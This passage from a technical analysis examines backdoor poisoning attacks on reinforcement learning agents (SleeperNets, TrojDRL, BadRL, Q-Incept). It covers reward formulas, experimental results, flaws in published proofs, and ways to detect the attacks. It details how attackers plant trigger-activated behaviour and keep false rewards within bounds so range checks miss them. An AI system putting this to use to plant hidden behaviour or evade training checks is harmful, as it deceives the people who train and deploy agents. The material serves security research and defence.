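At $\alpha=0$ this resembles the condition for static poisoning without the term for later bonuses, because the correction cancels those bonuses before they can add to the agent's expected return. A large enough $c$ therefore works at every discount factor below 1 in any fixed environment with bounded rewards, which was not true of the plain $\pm c$ scheme.

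In the left-hand bend example, the car earns 1 per step on the road, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and turning right ends a drive worth 99 from the next step on. This table gives the smallest $c$ that makes turning right as good as steering left, and the rewards the attacker would then record.

| $\alpha$ | $c$ must exceed | Reward for turning right | Reward for steering left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | −49.5 |
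| 0.5 | 24.75 | 24.75 | −74.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −99 |

The two recorded rewards are 99 apart in every row because a car that turns right on this bend loses 99, and the gap has to make up for the whole loss, however the attacker splits the gap between $c$ and $\alpha$. Adaptive poisoning leaves the gap the same size, but the attacker doesn't have to know the loss in advance or give every other triggered state a bonus suited to the worst bend.

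Rathbun and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing $\alpha$. A larger value makes the attack stronger but may make it harder for a neural network to generalise, because the false rewards then vary from state to state. A smaller value gives the network a simpler pattern to learn but lets future rewards influence the agent's choices more. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and report that the choice of $\alpha$ and $c$ made little difference in most tasks, though some tasks needed tuning.

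### Where practice leaves the theory

The estimate from one episode is right on average but can be far off in any one case, and how much this matters depends on the victim's algorithm. Suppose the state after the trigger is worth 50 on average, but in one drive the later rewards come to only 20. With $\alpha=1$ and a reward of 1 for obeying, the attacker records $1-0.99\times20=-18.8$. A learner that sums the recorded rewards adds back $0.99\times20=19.8$ and gets exactly 1, because the attacker subtracted the same amount. DQN instead adds its own estimate of the next state's value, about 49.5 after discounting, and gets 30.7. Most of the error averages out over many samples, but errors of this size make it hard to detect a difference of 1 or 2 between actions. PPO mixes recorded rewards with estimates, so it falls in between.

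A second difficulty for DQN is the age of its data. Early in training the car might last only ten steps from a given bend, so the next state is worth about 9.6 and the attacker records $-9.5$ for steering left. Much later the car never leaves the road and the next state is worth 100. If the old sample is still in the replay buffer, its target has become $-9.5+99=89.5$, while turning right is still worth 1, so the outdated reward trains the agent to steer left when the attacker wants it to turn right. The lemmas hold only when every reward in the buffer matches the current policy. PPO avoids most of the problem by discarding its data after each round of updates, and it is the only algorithm on which Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack in 2024. Shaping terms that change during training cause a similar mismatch, which Bahrpeyma traces to replay buffers and slowly updated target networks.

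The attack also departs from $M'$ in a way that the paper does not discuss. In $M'$, the agent sees the trigger and then acts. In SleeperNets, it acts on the clean observation, and the attacker adds the trigger to the record afterwards. The trigger therefore never causes a crash during training, but the target action appears in the poisoned record only as often as the agent takes it in ordinary driving. A skilled car almost never turns right on a left-hand bend, so the record of that bend holds many punished left turns and hardly any rewarded right turns. The agent learns there that steering left is bad, but it must learn mostly from other places, such as right-hand bends, that turning right is better than braking. Under TrojDRL's weak attack, the agent acts on the triggered image, so the rewarded action becomes more frequent in the data as the agent learns to take it.

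The published pseudocode also departs from the rule in the previous-step correction, where it subtracts the discounted false reward instead of the discounted value of the triggered state. That value is the false reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the pseudocode's correction is too large by $\gamma^2\hat V(s_{t+1},H)$. On the straight road, the correction would be 97.5 instead of 48.5. The excess would be an unearned bonus for the action before each trigger. The bonus is larger when the action leads to a more valuable state, so it would mostly favour choices that the agent was going to make anyway. However, benign states would no longer keep their true values, so the second theorem would not apply. The version in the conference proceedings has the same mistake.

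This may be a mistake only in the write-up, because the pseudocode cannot describe the program exactly. In the pseudocode, the attacker poisons $\beta$ times the number of steps in the episode, rounded down. For Bitcoin trading, $\beta$ was 0.005 per cent, so an episode shorter than 20,000 steps would contain no poisoned steps. The agent traded once a day on prices from 2020 to 2024, which is fewer than 2,000 days, yet the attack succeeded.

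## What the 2024 experiments measured

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks: the Atari games Breakout and Q*bert, car racing, Highway Merge (a self-driving simulator), Safety Car (the wheeled robot with distance sensors) and Bitcoin trading. They trained every agent with PPO and had it choose from a short list of actions, so steering and acceleration came in fixed steps. For each task, they first trained a clean agent until it stopped improving, then trained agents under SleeperNets and two static attacks, with three random seeds per setting.

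The static attacks were simplified versions of the published ones. TrojDRL-W is TrojDRL's weak attack, in which the attacker cannot override the agent's actions. BadRL-M picks its states as BadRL does but uses a hand-made trigger instead of a tuned one. Within each task, all three attacks used the same trigger and target action. Rathbun and colleagues did not tune the trigger because tuning can improve any of these attacks, and they wanted to compare the reward rules and the two kinds of access. Tuning also requires gradients from the victim's policy network, which they thought was too much access to grant an attacker.

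The 2024 experiments capped the poisoning rate at 0.03 per cent in the Atari games, 0.5 per cent in car racing, Highway Merge and Safety Car, and 0.005 per cent in Bitcoin trading. Below these rates, all three attacks reportedly lost much of their success. The experiments used target actions that could do serious damage at the wrong moment. For example, the Bitcoin agent had to learn to bet everything on a fall in the price, using data from the boom of 2020 to 2024.

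### Success and benign return

Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the benign return as a share of a clean agent's.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
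| Car racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

SleeperNets succeeded in all six tasks. TrojDRL-W nearly matched it in the first three, so the evidence for adaptive rewards comes from the other three. BadRL-M had a lower success rate than TrojDRL-W in every task, though it usually did no more harm to ordinary play.

BadRL-M did poorly partly because of how it was tested. Its attacker shows the trigger only in states where the target action would do the most damage, and Highway Merge has so few of these that the attacker poisoned far less data than the budget allowed. The experimenters then tested the agent with the trigger in every state. The success rate of 0.2 per cent mostly means that the agent had hardly ever seen the trigger in training.

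The table also shows only the best setting for each attack. The experimenters tried every attack with two values of $c$, but SleeperNets also had three values of $\alpha$, the weight on value cancellation, so in most tasks it had six settings. In Safety Car, all six reached 100 per cent success, which is good evidence that SleeperNets plants the behaviour more reliably there than TrojDRL-W does. SleeperNets' benign return was 96.5 per cent in one setting but between 73.6 and 94.0 per cent in the other five. The average over all six is 84.4 per cent, hardly better than either static attack, so the advantage in return in that row probably comes from picking the best of six noisy results.

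With only three runs, the average and standard deviation sometimes reveal the individual results. TrojDRL-W averaged 73.0 per cent in car racing, with a standard deviation of 46.7 points. Since no run can exceed 100 per cent, the only three results that fit are two of 100 per cent and one of about 19, none of them close to the average. Rathbun and colleagues mention that many of their experiments finish within a few hours on an ordinary processor, so more seeds would have taken little extra computing time.

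In car racing, the settings that evidently didn't work still gave success rates of 18 to 29 per cent. A rate of about 20 per cent probably means the attack had no effect, because the usual version of the game with discrete controls has five actions, and an agent that ignores the trigger will still turn right, the target action, some of the time. The paper doesn't give the clean agent's rate, which would settle the question.

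The benign returns come from the agent's scores during training, because those are the scores a victim would be watching. The TrojDRL-W attacker shows the trigger while the agent is driving, on average twice in a 400-step episode at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent. An agent that has learned the planted behaviour may then spin off the track, which lowers its return. The SleeperNets attacker adds the trigger after the episode ends, so the agent never sees it while driving. The planted behaviour may therefore account for some of TrojDRL-W's fall to 26.6 per cent in car racing. The victim would be alarmed either way, but the agent might drive better without the trigger than this figure suggests.

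The experimenters capped the ratios at 100 per cent. In Q*bert and Bitcoin trading, all three attacks reached the cap, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 points, so the claim that SleeperNets beat TrojDRL-W on return in every task can't be checked for those two.

### What value cancellation added

The runs with different values of $\alpha$ show how much of the gain came from cancelling later rewards. Without cancellation ($\alpha=0$), SleeperNets still reached at least 99.9 per cent success in Breakout, Q*bert, Safety Car and Bitcoin trading at the higher value of $c$. The two driving tasks were harder. This table gives their success rates.

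| Task and bonus | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, $c=5$ | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car racing, $c=10$ | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway Merge, $c=5$ | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway Merge, $c=10$ | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |

Car racing gives the paper's clearest evidence for cancellation. Only $\alpha$ changes along a row, and the attack goes from failure to complete success. The pattern also agrees with the condition derived earlier, $2c>(1-\alpha)\gamma\Delta V$. The experimenters did not measure how much later reward the agent loses by wrongly turning right, but suppose the loss is typically 40, a guess made to fit the results. Then $c$ would have to exceed 20 with no cancellation and 10 with half cancellation, while any positive $c$ would be enough with full cancellation. All six car-racing results fit, including the borderline one at $c=10$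 and $\alpha=0.5$, where the average and standard deviation again imply two runs at 100 per cent and one near 21.

One result in the first table seems not to fit this account. TrojDRL-W also uses no cancellation, yet at $c=10$ it succeeded in two of three runs, while SleeperNets at $\alpha=0$ failed. This may be because the TrojDRL-W agents drove so badly. An agent that will soon be off the track has little future reward to lose by turning right, so a bonus of 10 is enough to make it turn.

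Highway Merge fits the theory less well. At $c=5$ and full cancellation, the agent should learn to prefer the target action, but the results imply an attack success rate near 100 per cent in one run and near zero in two. A likely reason is that the attacker can reward only the merges to the right that the agent makes in ordinary driving, and a competent agent almost never makes one because its task is to merge left. A small bonus on so few examples may have little effect on what the agent learns. Car-racing agents turn right often, which may be why $c=5$ was enough for them.

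The success rates show no sign that a large $\alpha$ made learning harder for the network, which Rathbun and colleagues had thought possible. Full cancellation at the higher $c$ gave success rates of at least 99.3 per cent in all six tasks, and neither smaller value of $\alpha$ did so.

### The gain without cancellation

On Highway Merge, SleeperNets did far better than the static attacks even without cancellation ($\alpha=0$). Its 100 per cent attack success rate in the main comparison must come from runs at that setting, because the best result with cancellation was 99.3 per cent. In tests that varied $c$ at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, SleeperNets without cancellation reached 83.6 per cent at $c=10$, 98.9 per cent at $c=20$ and 100 per cent at $c=40$. Over the same range, TrojDRL-W rose only from 4 to 57 per cent, and BadRL-M never passed 0.2 per cent. SleeperNets kept at least 97.8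 per cent of a clean agent's return at every value of $c$ up to 50.

Rathbun and colleagues credit after-episode access for this. As they point out, the reward change at $\alpha=0$ is the same size in all three attacks, but this holds only on the triggered step. SleeperNets also corrects the reward on the step before. In their pseudocode, with $c=40$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it subtracts 39.6 from that reward if the agent obeys or adds 39.6 if it refuses, plus a term for the value of the state. At the same poisoning rate, SleeperNets therefore alters about twice as many rewards as TrojDRL-W.

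The previous-step correction should help, but the theory of optimal policies doesn't explain a gain this large. The correction affects attack success by removing the incentive to pursue later bonuses. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, those bonuses can weaken a static $\pm c$ by at most a quarter, so a static $c$ of 50 should work at least as well as a corrected $c$ of 37. In the experiment, TrojDRL-W reached 57 per cent success with $c=50$, while SleeperNets reached 84 per cent with $c=10$.

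Most of the gap on Highway Merge probably comes from how the network learns. The attacks may differ in how many examples of merging right they give the attacker to reward, though this is a guess. A TrojDRL-W agent acts on the triggered image, so once it has learned that merging right on that image ends in a crash, it stops doing so and the attacker has nothing left to reward. A SleeperNets agent acts on the clean image, and early in training it still merges right from time to time, whatever it has learned about the trigger. Applying a static $\pm c$ after the episode with no correction would test this explanation, but Rathbun and colleagues did not run that experiment.

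### How much data the attack needed

They also varied the poisoning rate on Highway Merge, with $c=40$ and $\alpha=0$. Each cell again gives success, then benign return.

| Poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% / 99.9% | 4.7% / 98.9% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 0.25% | 95.1% / 98.8% | 5.0% / 97.1% | 0.3% / 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% / 99.1% | 57.2% / 88.7% | 0.2% / 100% |
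| 1% | 100% / 96.5% | 73.0% / 82.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| 2.5% | 100% / 98.0% | 92.1% / 89.1% | 10.9% / 99.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% / 77.4% | 83.9% / 64.8% | 37.4% / 93.7% |

The last two columns reverse the labels TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M from the paper's appendix, where they are almost certainly swapped by mistake. In the main text, Rathbun and colleagues say that TrojDRL-W passed 90 per cent success at a rate of 2.5 per cent, losing 11 per cent of its return, and that BadRL-M never reached 40 per cent. Their separate experiment on $c$ also reports 57.2 per cent for TrojDRL-W, with a standard deviation of 29.0, in the same setting as the third row here. The appendix lists those figures under BadRL-M. Its labels would make BadRL the stronger rival on this task.

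SleeperNets needed much less poison than TrojDRL-W to succeed, but there was a sharp threshold. Its success rate rose from about 1 per cent to 95 per cent as the poisoning rate increased from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent. Below the threshold it had no advantage, and TrojDRL-W's success rate of 4.7 per cent was nominally higher. The theorems concern only the best policy, so they don't predict this threshold.

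They don't predict the bottom row either, where SleeperNets's return fell to 77.4 per cent of a clean agent's. The standard deviation was 36.3 points, which suggests that one run had a very low return and the other two were nearly normal. Interference between triggered and benign states inside the network could cause this, and so could the excess in the pseudocode's correction, if the program has it too. It is hard to say more from three runs.

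The 0.5 per cent setting appears in three of the paper's tables. TrojDRL-W has the same success rate in all three, but its benign return varies, at 91.4, 90.4 and 88.7 per cent. Differences of two or three points in return are therefore too small to interpret anywhere in these results.

### Stopping once the agent obeys

The lowest poisoning rates in the paper come from a rule used for all three attacks: the attacker stops poisoning while the attack's success rate is 100 per cent and resumes if it falls. SleeperNets benefited most because it often reached 100 per cent early in training. The share of steps it poisoned fell to 0.001 per cent in Breakout, a thirtieth of the budget, and to 0.0006 per cent in Bitcoin trading, about an eighth. The saving was smallest on Highway Merge, the only task where SleeperNets' poisoning rate did not end up well below those of the other attacks.

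These rates are averages over the whole run, most of which was clean, so they aren't directly comparable with the higher rates of 0.025 per cent in the TrojDRL experiments of Kiourti and colleagues and 0.003 per cent that Cui and colleagues reported for BadRL. If the SleeperNets attacker poisoned Breakout at the full 0.03 per cent while active, the poisoning lasted for only about a thirtieth of the training steps. The agent still needed concentrated poison at the start, and the Highway Merge results show the effect of starting with too low a rate. The paper's introduction reports success at rates below 0.05 per cent, but the budget in three of the six tasks was ten times that.

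The result also seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that a single block of poison on Breakout failed no matter when in training it came. The two can be reconciled because a SleeperNets attacker can resume poisoning as soon as the agent begins to forget, whereas the 2019 attacker had used the whole budget at once.

To stop at the right moment, the attacker must know the current success rate, which means querying the victim's policy throughout training. Rathbun and colleagues list states and rewards as the only things SleeperNets must be able to change, and they describe an attacker with access to observations, actions, rewards and finished episodes. An intruder on the training machine could probably query the network too, but the realised rates apply only to an attacker who can do so, so the budgets are a fairer basis for comparing attacks.

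### Stronger rivals and unreported reward sizes

None of the baselines was the strongest published form of its attack. This hardly matters for TrojDRL on Atari, where the weak version did almost as well as the strong one in 2019. It might matter a good deal on Highway Merge, because forcing the agent to merge right would supply the examples it never produces by itself. Rathbun and colleagues object that a victim can detect forced actions more easily and that, in theory, an attacker doesn't need them. Both are reasonable grounds for leaving forced actions out of a test of reward rules, but they don't show how the full TrojDRL attack would have scored.

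The comparison put BadRL at a greater disadvantage because it left out BadRL's tuned trigger. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the trigger can improve on TrojDRL's success rate in Atari games when the attacker can poison only a little data.

Later work confirms that the trigger deserves more attention than it got in the 2024 experiments. The attack in *TooBadRL* (2025) tunes when the trigger appears, which parts of the observation it changes, and the values it puts there. With PPO, it succeeded 97 to 99.9 per cent of the time on four simulated control tasks (Acrobot, BipedalWalker, Pendulum and Hopper), while the agents' ordinary performance stayed close to that of clean ones. None of these was among the six tasks used in 2024, so the results can't be used to rank it against SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues expected that a tuned trigger would reduce the data SleeperNets needs,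 but left that for others to test.

A larger gap is that the experimenters report $c$ and $\alpha$ for every run but not the size of the false rewards, which neither setting limits at $\alpha=1$. In car racing, the one task where no tested setting worked without cancellation, the attacker had to subtract the whole value of the next state. The experimenters did not clip the false rewards or check whether the game could have given them.

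## What happens when rewards must stay within bounds, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Rathbun and colleagues, who had invented SleeperNets, examined the size of its false rewards in work they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. A simple range check can detect a reward below the true minimum $L$ or above the true maximum $U$, and routine clipping may remove most of it before the agent learns from it.

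Rathbun and colleagues measured the problem on Q\*bert, where the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. With no limit on reward size, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced false rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6. A range check would catch these immediately. Clipping wouldn't alert the trainer, but it would change the 6 to 1 and the −5 to 0. They therefore added a rule that any serious attacker should keep every false reward between $L$ and $U$.

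The case for bounding rewards is strongest for games, which have published scoring rules. A trader's profit on one day has no obvious ceiling, so a range check on the Bitcoin task would need a generous limit and miss more false rewards. Normalising rewards also protects less than clipping them. Dividing every reward by the same number shrinks true and false rewards alike and leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so a false reward keeps its influence unless the program also caps it.

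### One environment that defeats every bonus

The counterexample resembles the survival example of 2024. In the Start state, the target action $a^+$ ends the episode with no reward. The other action, $a$, leads to a state called Prosper, where the agent earns 1 at every step. All rewards lie in $[0,1]$, so when the trigger appears in Start, the attacker can pay at most 1 for obeying and can take away nothing more than the reward for refusing, which was already 0. The two actions are then worth

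$$Q(a^+)=1,\qquad Q(a)=0+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, refusing is worth 99. Obeying is the worse choice at any discount factor above a half.

This result is stronger than the one from 2024, where the reward for surviving grew with the attacker's bonus $c$. Here the prosperous state always gives a reward of 1 and the range caps the bonus at 1, so the attack fails in the same environment for every choice of constants. Lowering the rewards in Prosper doesn't help the attacker much either, because the attacker must keep the true reward on every step between two benign states and can therefore change the reward on at most a fraction $2\beta$ of the steps. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, setting all of those rewards to 0 would reduce the value of Prosper from 100 to about 99.

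Rathbun and colleagues also show that forcing the agent to take the target action, as in TrojDRL's strong attack, changes neither value. The agent only collects more experience of an action that ends its episode.

### What clipping does to each scheme

In Start, clipping makes the static and adaptive schemes identical. A static bonus of $c$ becomes 1 and a penalty of $-c$ becomes 0, provided that $c$ is at least 1. The adaptive attacker wants to pay $1-0=1$ for obeying, since the episode then ends, and $0-99=-99$ for refusing, which clipping raises to 0. Either way the attacker pays

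$$R'=\begin{cases}U & a=a^+\\ L & a\neq a^+\end{cases}$$

In most other states the adaptive scheme does worse than the static one. For the car on the wide, straight road, the adaptive rewards were −48.5 for obeying and −49.5 for refusing. Clipping to $[0,1]$ turns both into 0, which removes the difference of 1 that taught the agent to obey. A static attacker can still give 1 for obeying and 0 for refusing, and this succeeds because one turn of the wheel does no harm on this road.

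With full cancellation and rewards in $[0,1]$, the clipped adaptive rule favours the target action only if that action leads to a state with a value of about 1 or less. This happens when the action is fatal, and perhaps early in training, when the agent earns little reward anywhere. Value cancellation works by making rewards very negative, so a lower bound on rewards removes the part of the scheme that distinguished it from a fixed bonus.

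### How much a bounded reward can outweigh

The same comparison gives a general condition. Let $\Delta V$ again be the loss in next-state value from taking the target action. If the attacker pays $U$ for obeying and $L$ for refusing, and later triggers are too rare to matter, the target action is better when

$$U-L>\gamma\,\Delta V$$

This is the earlier static condition, $2c>\gamma\Delta V$, with $2c$ replaced by the width of the range, $U-L$. Every reward must lie between $L$ and $U$, so an attacker who changes only the reward on the triggered step cannot create a larger gap between actions.

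In Breakout, the attack's success can depend on whether rewards are bounded to $[-1,1]$ or $[0,1]$. In the earlier estimate, losing a ball on any life but the last reduced the agent's discounted reward by about 1.7. The attacker can outweigh that loss with the maximum reward gap of 2 that $[-1,1]$ allows, but not with the gap of 1 that $[0,1]$ allows.

For rewards in $[0,1]$, $\Delta V$ cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition holds in every state if $\gamma$ is below a half. Useful discount factors are much higher, so success depends on the task. The design of the rewards matters as much as the width of the range. In the table below, the car is on the left-hand bend and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Turning right takes the car off the road and ends the episode, and the attacker sets the reward on the triggered step to $U$ or $L$. A clean agent would learn to stay on the road in all four versions.

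| True rewards | Range | Value of obeying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step on the road, 0 for leaving it | 0 to 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 1 per step, −1 for leaving | −1 to 1 | 1 | 98 |
| 1 per step, −100 for leaving | −100 to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 per step, −1 for leaving | −1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the last two versions, the attack succeeds with every reward inside the range. A large crash penalty widens the range, which lets the attacker penalize the correct action just as heavily. If the only reward is a crash penalty, the attacker overwrites it on the triggered step, and the agent is no longer penalized for leaving the road. Rewards for staying on the road protect the agent better because they arrive after the triggered step, when the attacker can rarely change them.

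Rathbun and colleagues also suggest that a task's design might itself limit trojan attacks. Their example is Highway Merge, which gives only positive rewards and ends the episode at a crash. The condition supports this suggestion for attacks that falsify only rewards, but their next attack also alters the recorded actions.

### Q-Incept rewrites the recorded action

Rangi and colleagues found in 2022 that an attacker who must keep rewards within bounds can replace an agent's whole policy by also changing the agent's actions. Q-Incept, a trojan attack proposed by Rathbun and colleagues, changes the record of the agent's actions, not the actions themselves. The attacker needs access to that record after an episode ends.

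Suppose the car steers left on a left-hand bend and stays on the road. In the altered record, the checkerboard was in view, the car turned right and earned a reward of 1, and the next image shows the road ahead. A learner trained on this record values turning right at a checkerboard at $1+99=100$. If the attacker adds the trigger to a left turn without changing the action, the reward becomes 0 and the left turn is worth 99. Both actions are now followed by the same good outcome, so $\Delta V$ drops out of the comparison and a reward difference of 1 is enough to make the learner prefer the target action.

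Q-Incept records a right turn that the car never made. TrojDRL forces the car to turn right, so the car ends up in the ditch and the agent learns that the turn leads there. SleeperNets has too few target actions to work with on such a bend, whereas Q-Incept can record as many as its budget allows. In most of the tests, Q-Incept rewrote the action on about half of the steps it poisoned.

To find good outcomes, the attacker must train a second network alongside the victim agent, using the agent's clean experience to estimate $Q$. The attacker uses this estimate to concentrate on steps where the agent's action was unusually good or bad.

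### What the theorems guarantee

The theory describes a simpler version of this. If the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the poisoned process $M'$ transitions as though the agent had taken the best available action. The attacker then adds a bonus for the target action, or a penalty for any other action, and adjusts the reward on the previous step so that the values of benign states don't change.

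The reward range limits the size of this correction, which in turn limits the bonus or penalty. Suppose rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and the reward on the step before the trigger was 0.4. The attacker can lower it by at most 0.4 to cancel a bonus, or raise it by at most 0.6 to cancel a penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bonus can therefore be at most 0.404 and the penalty at most 0.606.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in this process, the target action has the highest action value in every triggered state, whatever the agent's current policy. They also prove that a policy is optimal in the benign states of $M'$ exactly when it is optimal in the true environment. The attacker's two aims are therefore compatible while every reward stays within bounds.

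The claim about triggered states is slightly too strong, because the proof drops the upper and lower caps on the false reward "without loss of generality". With the caps in place, the construction guarantees in general only that no other action beats the target action. The car, for example, earns 1 at every step on the road. The reward for the step before the trigger is already 1 and cannot go higher, so the attacker cannot cancel a penalty and therefore may not impose one. The best action on the triggered step also earns 1, which leaves no room for a bonus. Turning right and steering left both have a value of 100, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The same tie occurs in a game with sparse points when the reward is 0 on both steps.

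One step in the proof about benign states is also wrong as printed. It assumes that a policy's value in $M'$ can never exceed its value in $M$, which is the reverse of a lemma the paper has just proved. The theorem still holds, because the proof needs this step only for the best policy in $M'$, and a separate lemma shows that this policy has the same value in both processes.

The practical attack avoids the tie by giving a reward of exactly $U$ or $L$ on every triggered step, then correcting the previous step's reward as far as the range permits. This gives the agent a strict preference, but benign states no longer keep their exact values. Rathbun and colleagues report that the change raised attack success and left the ordinary return about the same.

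The assumptions about triggered states, discrete actions and an optimal learner carry over from SleeperNets. The theory also assumes access to the true $Q$ values, but the attacker can only estimate them. On Highway Merge, the estimates had large errors.

### Seven tasks with bounded rewards

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with TrojDRL and SleeperNets on seven tasks, using PPO, five random seeds per setting and 100 test episodes per agent. The tasks were four Atari games, Highway Merge, Safety Car and CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network. Attackers could only give rewards in the range from the smallest to the largest true reward seen so far in training. TrojDRL used $c=100$, so that clipping always produced $U$ or $L$, and SleeperNets used full value cancellation with $c=1$. In each cell, the attack success rate at the lower poisoning rate comes first.

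| Task | Poisoning rates | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.1%, 0.3% | 100%, 100% | 20.0%, 55.6% | 15.4%, 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.1%, 0.3% | 89.5%, 100% | 45.9%, 0% | 44.0%, 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.1%, 0.3% | 60.1%, 100% | 42.7%, 11.3% | 48.9%, 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.05%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99.1%, 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.05%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% | 84.0%, 87.0% | 53.4%, 54.0% |
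| CAGE-2 | 0.5%, 1% | 30.6%, 93.2% | 0%, 0.1% | 0%, 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 7.5%, 10% | 53.0%, 61.6% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 3.3%, 1.2% |

The results across tasks fit the condition fairly well. In Breakout the target action is to do nothing, which rarely does much harm, and every attack succeeded with bounded rewards. In Frogger the target action is to move down, which can lose the game at once, and both older attacks failed at the higher rate. For Safety Car, Rathbun and colleagues suggest that weak acceleration makes accelerating at the wrong time relatively harmless.

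Raising the poisoning rate sometimes made the older attacks less successful. In Frogger, an increase from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent cut the success rate of SleeperNets from 45.9 per cent to zero in all five runs, and that of TrojDRL from 44.0 to 4.4 per cent. Success rates also fell in Pacman, but by less. Rathbun and colleagues note the effect without explaining it. One possible explanation is that the agent learned its task in $M'$ better. If obeying the trigger is the worse choice even after the bonus, more triggered samples give the agent more evidence of that. The low success rates at 0.3 per cent would then reflect the correct solution to the poisoned problem, and the rates above 40 per cent at 0.1 per cent would reflect incomplete learning.

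CAGE-2 and Highway Merge were the hardest tasks, and neither older attack passed 6 per cent success on them. On Highway Merge, Q-Incept averaged 61.6 per cent at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 23 points. In the 2024 experiments, SleeperNets with unlimited rewards had reached 100 per cent on this task at a rate of 0.5 per cent, so limiting the rewards removed nearly all of its success, even with twenty times the share of poisoned steps. Because training lasted only 100,000 steps, the 10 per cent rate amounts to about 10,000 poisoned steps, compared with about 45,000 for 0.3 per cent of the Q\*bert run.

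Training may also be too short for the attacker's own network to learn which actions are good. To test this, Rathbun and colleagues gave Q-Incept a $Q$ estimate trained to convergence beforehand, and success rose to 93.4 per cent. This variant assumes that the attacker already has access to the victim's task, an assumption the 2024 paper criticised in BadRL.

### How fair the comparison was

An experiment on CAGE-2 tested Q-Incept without its rewriting of recorded actions, keeping its choice of steps and its reward changes. Success stayed below 5 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for the full attack. Better step selection and bounded rewards would therefore not have been enough to make the older attacks succeed there.

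The version of SleeperNets in the table was probably not the best for bounded rewards. Rathbun and colleagues chose full cancellation because it pushes the rewards furthest and so uses the whole range. But after clipping, it often gives a reward of $L$ whether or not the agent obeys. With no cancellation and a large $c$, SleeperNets would have given rewards of $U$ or $L$, as TrojDRL did, while keeping its after-episode access. Rathbun and colleagues did not report that setting.

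SleeperNets beat TrojDRL on Q\*bert and Safety Car, which the clipped reward rule alone can't explain. Its result of 55.6 per cent on Q\*bert varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 39.3 points. The comparison omitted BadRL on the grounds that its tuned trigger could improve any attack and that it had done worse than TrojDRL without one.

Q-Incept agents sometimes scored lower in ordinary play than agents poisoned by rival attacks. On Pacman at the higher poisoning rate, they averaged 583 points, compared with 666 for SleeperNets agents and 671 for TrojDRL agents. At the lower rate, Q-Incept agents averaged 457 and SleeperNets agents 585. Scores varied widely between runs, but Q-Incept trailed at both rates. The older attacks, however, had mostly failed to plant a trojan on this game. Elsewhere the returns were close or favoured Q-Incept.

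The attack also needs a minimum poisoning rate to work reliably. On Q\*bert, it succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.03 per cent, but only 21.1 per cent of the time at 0.01 per cent. SleeperNets achieved similar results in 2024 with no limit on its rewards.

In a short test against DQN, again on Q\*bert, Q-Incept had success rates of 92.6 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent and 88.5 per cent at 1 per cent, with normal returns. Rathbun and colleagues altered samples as the victim drew them from the replay buffer, because poison stored early in training loses its effect as the agent changes. Stale rewards are thus a problem for Q-Incept under DQN, as they are for SleeperNets, and this remedy requires continuous access to the victim's replay buffer.

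### What the training record can show

A trainer who inspects only the rewards can tell these attacks apart. A static attack with a large $c$ repeats the same impossible values, while an adaptive attack produces impossible values that change from state to state. Q-Incept produces no impossible values, and its rewards on Q\*bert looked just like natural ones when Rathbun and colleagues plotted them.

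A reward can be within bounds and still be wrong for the step where it appears. For example, a Breakout record might show a point when no brick broke. A trainer who can recompute the reward from the game state would catch this, and would also catch a static bonus of 1 that passes a range check. Recomputing rewards requires trusted copies of the reward function and the original observations, which an intruder on the same machine may also have accessed.

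Rewritten actions leave a different kind of evidence. In the altered record, a car turns right on a left-hand bend and continues along the road, which could not happen in the simulator. If the simulator has no randomness, replaying the recorded actions would produce a different drive from the recorded one. A log of the agent's actions kept on a separate machine would also differ from the record. Rathbun and colleagues tested neither check, but they recommend isolating the systems used for training.

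Q-Incept's second learner slows training. On Q\*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with 987 under TrojDRL and 1,038 under SleeperNets. The researchers acknowledge that a victim might notice the slowdown.

### BehaviorGuard watches the agent's choices

Many buyers of a trained agent receive only its policy and never see its training record, so it makes no difference to them whether the false rewards were fixed, adaptive or bounded. *BehaviorGuard*, a 2026 defence for this situation, examines only the probabilities the trained agent assigns to its actions.

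The defender first runs the task cleanly and records the average probability $\mu_k$ of each action $k$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_k$. At each later step $t$, the defence computes a drift score from the agent's actual probabilities $p_{t,k}$:

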